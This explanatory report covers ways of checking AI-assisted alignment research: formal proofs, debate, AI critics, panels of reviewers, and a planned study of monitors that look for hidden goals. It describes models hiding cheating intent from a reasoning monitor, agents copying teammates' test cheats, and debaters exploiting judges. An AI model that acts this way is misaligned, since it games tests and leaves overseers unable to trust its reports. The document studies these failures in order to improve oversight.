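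The formal theorem may also be narrower than the paper it comes with. Of the 290 results with Lean code in OpenAI's October collection, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. One paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the code's main theorem is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never said the code covered more.

In December, OpenAI posted six papers arguing against the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the sphere's smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample in a public build, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. OpenAI also claims in the papers that there are infinitely many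 counterexamples. Someone who hears that Lean checked the proof might assume that the check covered this broader claim too.

Formal proofs can also cover programs. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input, which no set of tests could do. Here too, "correct" means that the code matches a formal description, and somebody has to check that the description is right.

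Alignment theorems may also rest on assumptions that don't hold for real AI systems. Suppose an AI proves that the honest side always wins a debate between two models if the judge's mistakes are random. Lean can confirm the proof, but real judges may make the same mistake repeatedly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Voudouris and colleagues showing that such systematic mistakes could let a dishonest debater win. Researchers need experiments and judgement to decide which kind of mistake real judges make, because a proof checker can't establish this.

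### Conceptual arguments

Suppose an AI argues that a model has no hidden goal because its written reasoning never mentions one. A reviewer can start by listing what must be true for the argument to work. The written reasoning must reveal what drives the model's behaviour, the tests must have included situations where a hidden goal would matter, and whoever read the reasoning must have been able to recognise such a goal. If these premises are independent and the reviewer is 90% sure of each, they should be only 73% sure of all three. Writing the list takes perhaps an hour, and it mainly helps the reviewer find premises that the argument never mentions.

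The next step is to find the strongest objection to the most important premise. Vaid describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's reasoning to detect cheating. When training also rewarded the model for satisfying the monitor, and the optimization was strong enough, the model kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid its intention. Written reasoning therefore doesn't always reveal what drives a model, so the argument needs evidence about how the model in question was trained. AI can suggest objections like this one, but Kirgis and colleagues' AI reviewers buried serious objections among minor ones. It may help to ask the AI for the objection that would most change the conclusion and have a person decide how serious it is.

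Finally, the reviewer can ask for a prediction that could fail. For example, if an argument assumes that written reasoning reveals hidden goals, then models that researchers have deliberately trained to have a hidden goal should mention it in their reasoning. If most of them don't, there is good reason to doubt the argument. Even if they do, the assumption could still fail for goals that arose by accident, since planted goals may show up more readily. The checks on experiments apply to this test too. When an argument yields no prediction that anyone can test in time, the reviewer has only the list and the objections.

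AI still seems to be of limited help with such judgements. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested models on both open-ended research tasks and tasks with clear answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models also designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of them useful.

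### AI critics and debate

Researchers have tried for years to use AI to help people judge AI. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that wrote criticisms of code. Contractors hid subtle bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written, and CriticGPT and other contractors then reviewed the programs. CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs than the human reviewers did, though the reviewers typically had five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know some of the libraries.

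CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, and longer criticisms tended to point out more real bugs but also more false ones. When contractors edited CriticGPT's comments, the edited versions caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and included fewer false ones. The contractors who planted the bugs also described them, and usually rated their own descriptions more highly than independent raters did.

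McAleese and colleagues then ran CriticGPT on answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When it criticised an answer, a second reviewer who read the criticism agreed 24% of the time that the answer had a serious problem. Second reviewers who had no criticism to read found a serious problem in only 6% of answers first rated flawless. Part of the difference comes from CriticGPT choosing which answers to criticise, but directing reviewers to those answers is also useful. However, about three in four of its objections were wrong or didn't matter much. CriticGPT is far behind current models, and the programs were short, so these figures are mostly of historical interest.

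In a debate, two AI models defend opposite answers and a judge picks the winner, in the hope that lies are easier to refute than to defend. Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that the judges hadn't read. Debates between strong models helped weaker judges answer correctly, and helped more when the debaters were more persuasive. But the debaters could read the story, so they may have helped mainly by telling the judge what was in it. According to Carro and colleagues, another experiment that year found that when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Someone reviewing an AI-written argument often has the same information as the AI, too.

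Newer results are mixed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 with 70.1% accuracy after a debate. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

Carro and colleagues found the opposite pattern. In five experiments with 507 people, they used topics on which about half of the participants began with a false general belief, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. When a single model argued for one answer, right or wrong, accuracy went from 51% to 49%. The debate group may have started below 50% partly by bad luck, in which case some of its gain would have happened without the debate. Its final accuracy was also not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. However, in a larger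 pool of people who had read debates, those who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for the whole pool.

Debate helped AI judges less. When Carro and colleagues gave the judges no false beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. The two studies used different topics and set up the judges differently, so it is unclear which result would hold for judging research.

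Developers can also use debate in training, with an AI judge deciding the rewards. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found less cheating than with ordinary training on AI feedback, but Carro and colleagues cite another experiment from the same year in which the debaters learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate worked best, though all four became less effective as the overseen system got stronger. For now, debate seems more useful for finding objections than for settling whether an argument is sound.

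### Why five copies are not five reviewers

A laboratory with plenty of computing power could run several copies of the same AI reviewer and reject any output that at least one copy objects to. If each copy caught 80% of flaws and their misses were independent, five copies would all miss a given flaw 0.2⁵ of the time, or about 1 time in 3,000.

But copies of one model have the same training. Suppose 15% of flaws are of a kind that the model never notices. Each copy then catches about 94% of the others, which still makes 80% overall. The share of flaws that n copies all miss is

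missed = b + (1 − b) × mⁿ

where b is the share in the blind spot, here 0.15, and m is the chance that one copy misses a flaw outside it, here about 0.06.

| Reviewers | Missed, if misses are independent | Missed, with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 20% | 20% |
| Two copies | 4% | 15.3% |
| Five copies | 0.03% | 15.0% |
| One copy and a person | 8% | 8% |
| Five copies and a person | 0.01% | 6.0% |

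The person in the table catches 60% of flaws, fewer than the model does, but is as likely to catch flaws in the model's blind spot as any others. Pairing that person with one copy of the model helps more than adding four more copies. The extra copies may also reject more good work. If each copy wrongly objects to 10% of sound outputs, independently of the others, five copies together reject 41%.

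A team can estimate how often two reviewers miss the same errors by planting known errors in the work they review. If each reviewer misses 20 of 100 planted errors and their misses are independent, both should miss about four. If both miss 16, the second reviewer adds little, catching only four of the 20 errors the first missed.

In Carro and colleagues' experiments with panels of AI judges, seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were not clearly more accurate than three, and discussion could make panels less accurate. In panels of three where two judges started with a true general belief and one with a false one, accuracy fell from 93% to 82% when the judges had to reach agreement. Judges in the minority tended to switch to the majority's view, and did so more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Panels of seven judges drawn from different companies' models improved from 58% to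 64% accuracy after discussion.

The different models also had different invented backgrounds, which may explain part of the improvement. Because Carro and colleagues planted the false beliefs, the figures don't measure how often copies of a model share mistakes in an ordinary review. Still, it seems wise to use models from different companies and have each write its review before it sees the others'. Those models may have learned from much of the same text, so a person should also review the work when a mistake would be serious.

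### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents working on the same project can also lose their independence by reading each other's work. In Vaid's experiments, which used about 20,000 agents in all, teams shared a file listing each agent's code and whether it had been accepted. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

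Good reviewing didn't stop agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and had an excellent false acceptance rate, approving only 1 of 172 cheats. But of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file, almost always marked as rejected, 59 cheated themselves. The rejected code may have shown them how to pass a test that honest code couldn't pass.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two. Warnings worked much less well once the cheat was marked as accepted in the shared file. A team could remove cheats from the file when it rejects them, and report faulty tests to all the agents at once. Vaid didn't test removing cheats, but agents that saw an empty file rarely cheated unless their instructions said that passing the visible tests was enough.

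Models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, got a similar result from 200 runs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a project that already contained an approved cheat. No run copied or removed the cheat. Mawer concludes that the danger lies in the rules for accepting work, not in the existing code, but the choice of model could also explain the result. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so it is uncertain how much cheating would spread through a real research project.

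### A small study from question to publication

A study could combine these checks to test the doubtful premise above, that a model's written reasoning would reveal a hidden goal. In the scheme proposed below, two researchers would have agents train several models with planted goals, build an AI monitor that reads the models' reasoning, and count how often the monitor finds the goal. The hours are rough guesses of the time people would spend.

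| Stage | Work for AI | Work for people | Hours for an exploratory post | Hours if a release may depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Models from two companies each give their strongest objection | List the premises; decide whether the experiment would answer the question | 2 | 8 |
| Plan | Draft the analysis | Fix the main comparison and say what result would count as failure | 2 | 4 |
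| Code | Write it; a different model rewrites the scoring | Write hidden tests; read the scoring and exclusion code | 3 | 12 |
| Runs | Train the models; a separate AI reads every log | Read the flagged logs and a random sample of the rest | 1 | 8 |
| Analysis | Produce the results | Run the monitor once on held-out models; recompute the main result from raw data | 2 | 6 |
| Write-up | Draft the paper | Compare each claim with the plan and the logs | 2 | 8 |
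| Replication | None | An outsider repeats the study without knowing the result | 0 | 40 |

One researcher prepares the held-out models, giving them goals that neither the agents nor the other researcher knows. If the monitor finds only the goals the agents planted, it has probably learned to recognise those particular goals. The researchers also keep rejected code out of the files the agents share.

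People have to make three of the decisions themselves: whether the question is worth asking in this form, whether the plan could produce a failure, and how broad a claim to publish. If the monitor does well, they can say that it found planted goals in these models. An AI-written draft might easily include the broader claim that written reasoning reveals hidden goals in general, which the evidence wouldn't support.

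The last two columns differ because the harm from an error differs. A check is worth doing if

p × k × H > c

where p is the chance that the result is still wrong, k is the share of such errors that the check would catch, H is the harm an error would do, measured in hours of work, and c is the hours the check takes. If there is a 10% chance that the result is wrong and a replication would catch 70% of errors, then 40 hours of replication are worthwhile when an error would cost more than about 570 hours. An exploratory post that sends two readers down a blind alley for a week each costs far less than that. A paper that helps persuade a company to release a dangerous model could do harm that is hard to express in hours at all.

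The weakest step is the first one, where the researchers decide whether they can learn anything from planted goals about goals that arise by accident in training. If they can't, the result will be irrelevant to the decision, even if the code passes every test and the replicator gets the same number. AI objections may help, though METR's results suggest that models are still worse than people at this kind of judgement. Before training any model, the researchers could also ask a colleague who doubts the approach to write down which result would change their mind. If no result would, the researchers should find out why before they spend the other 78 hours or so on the study.
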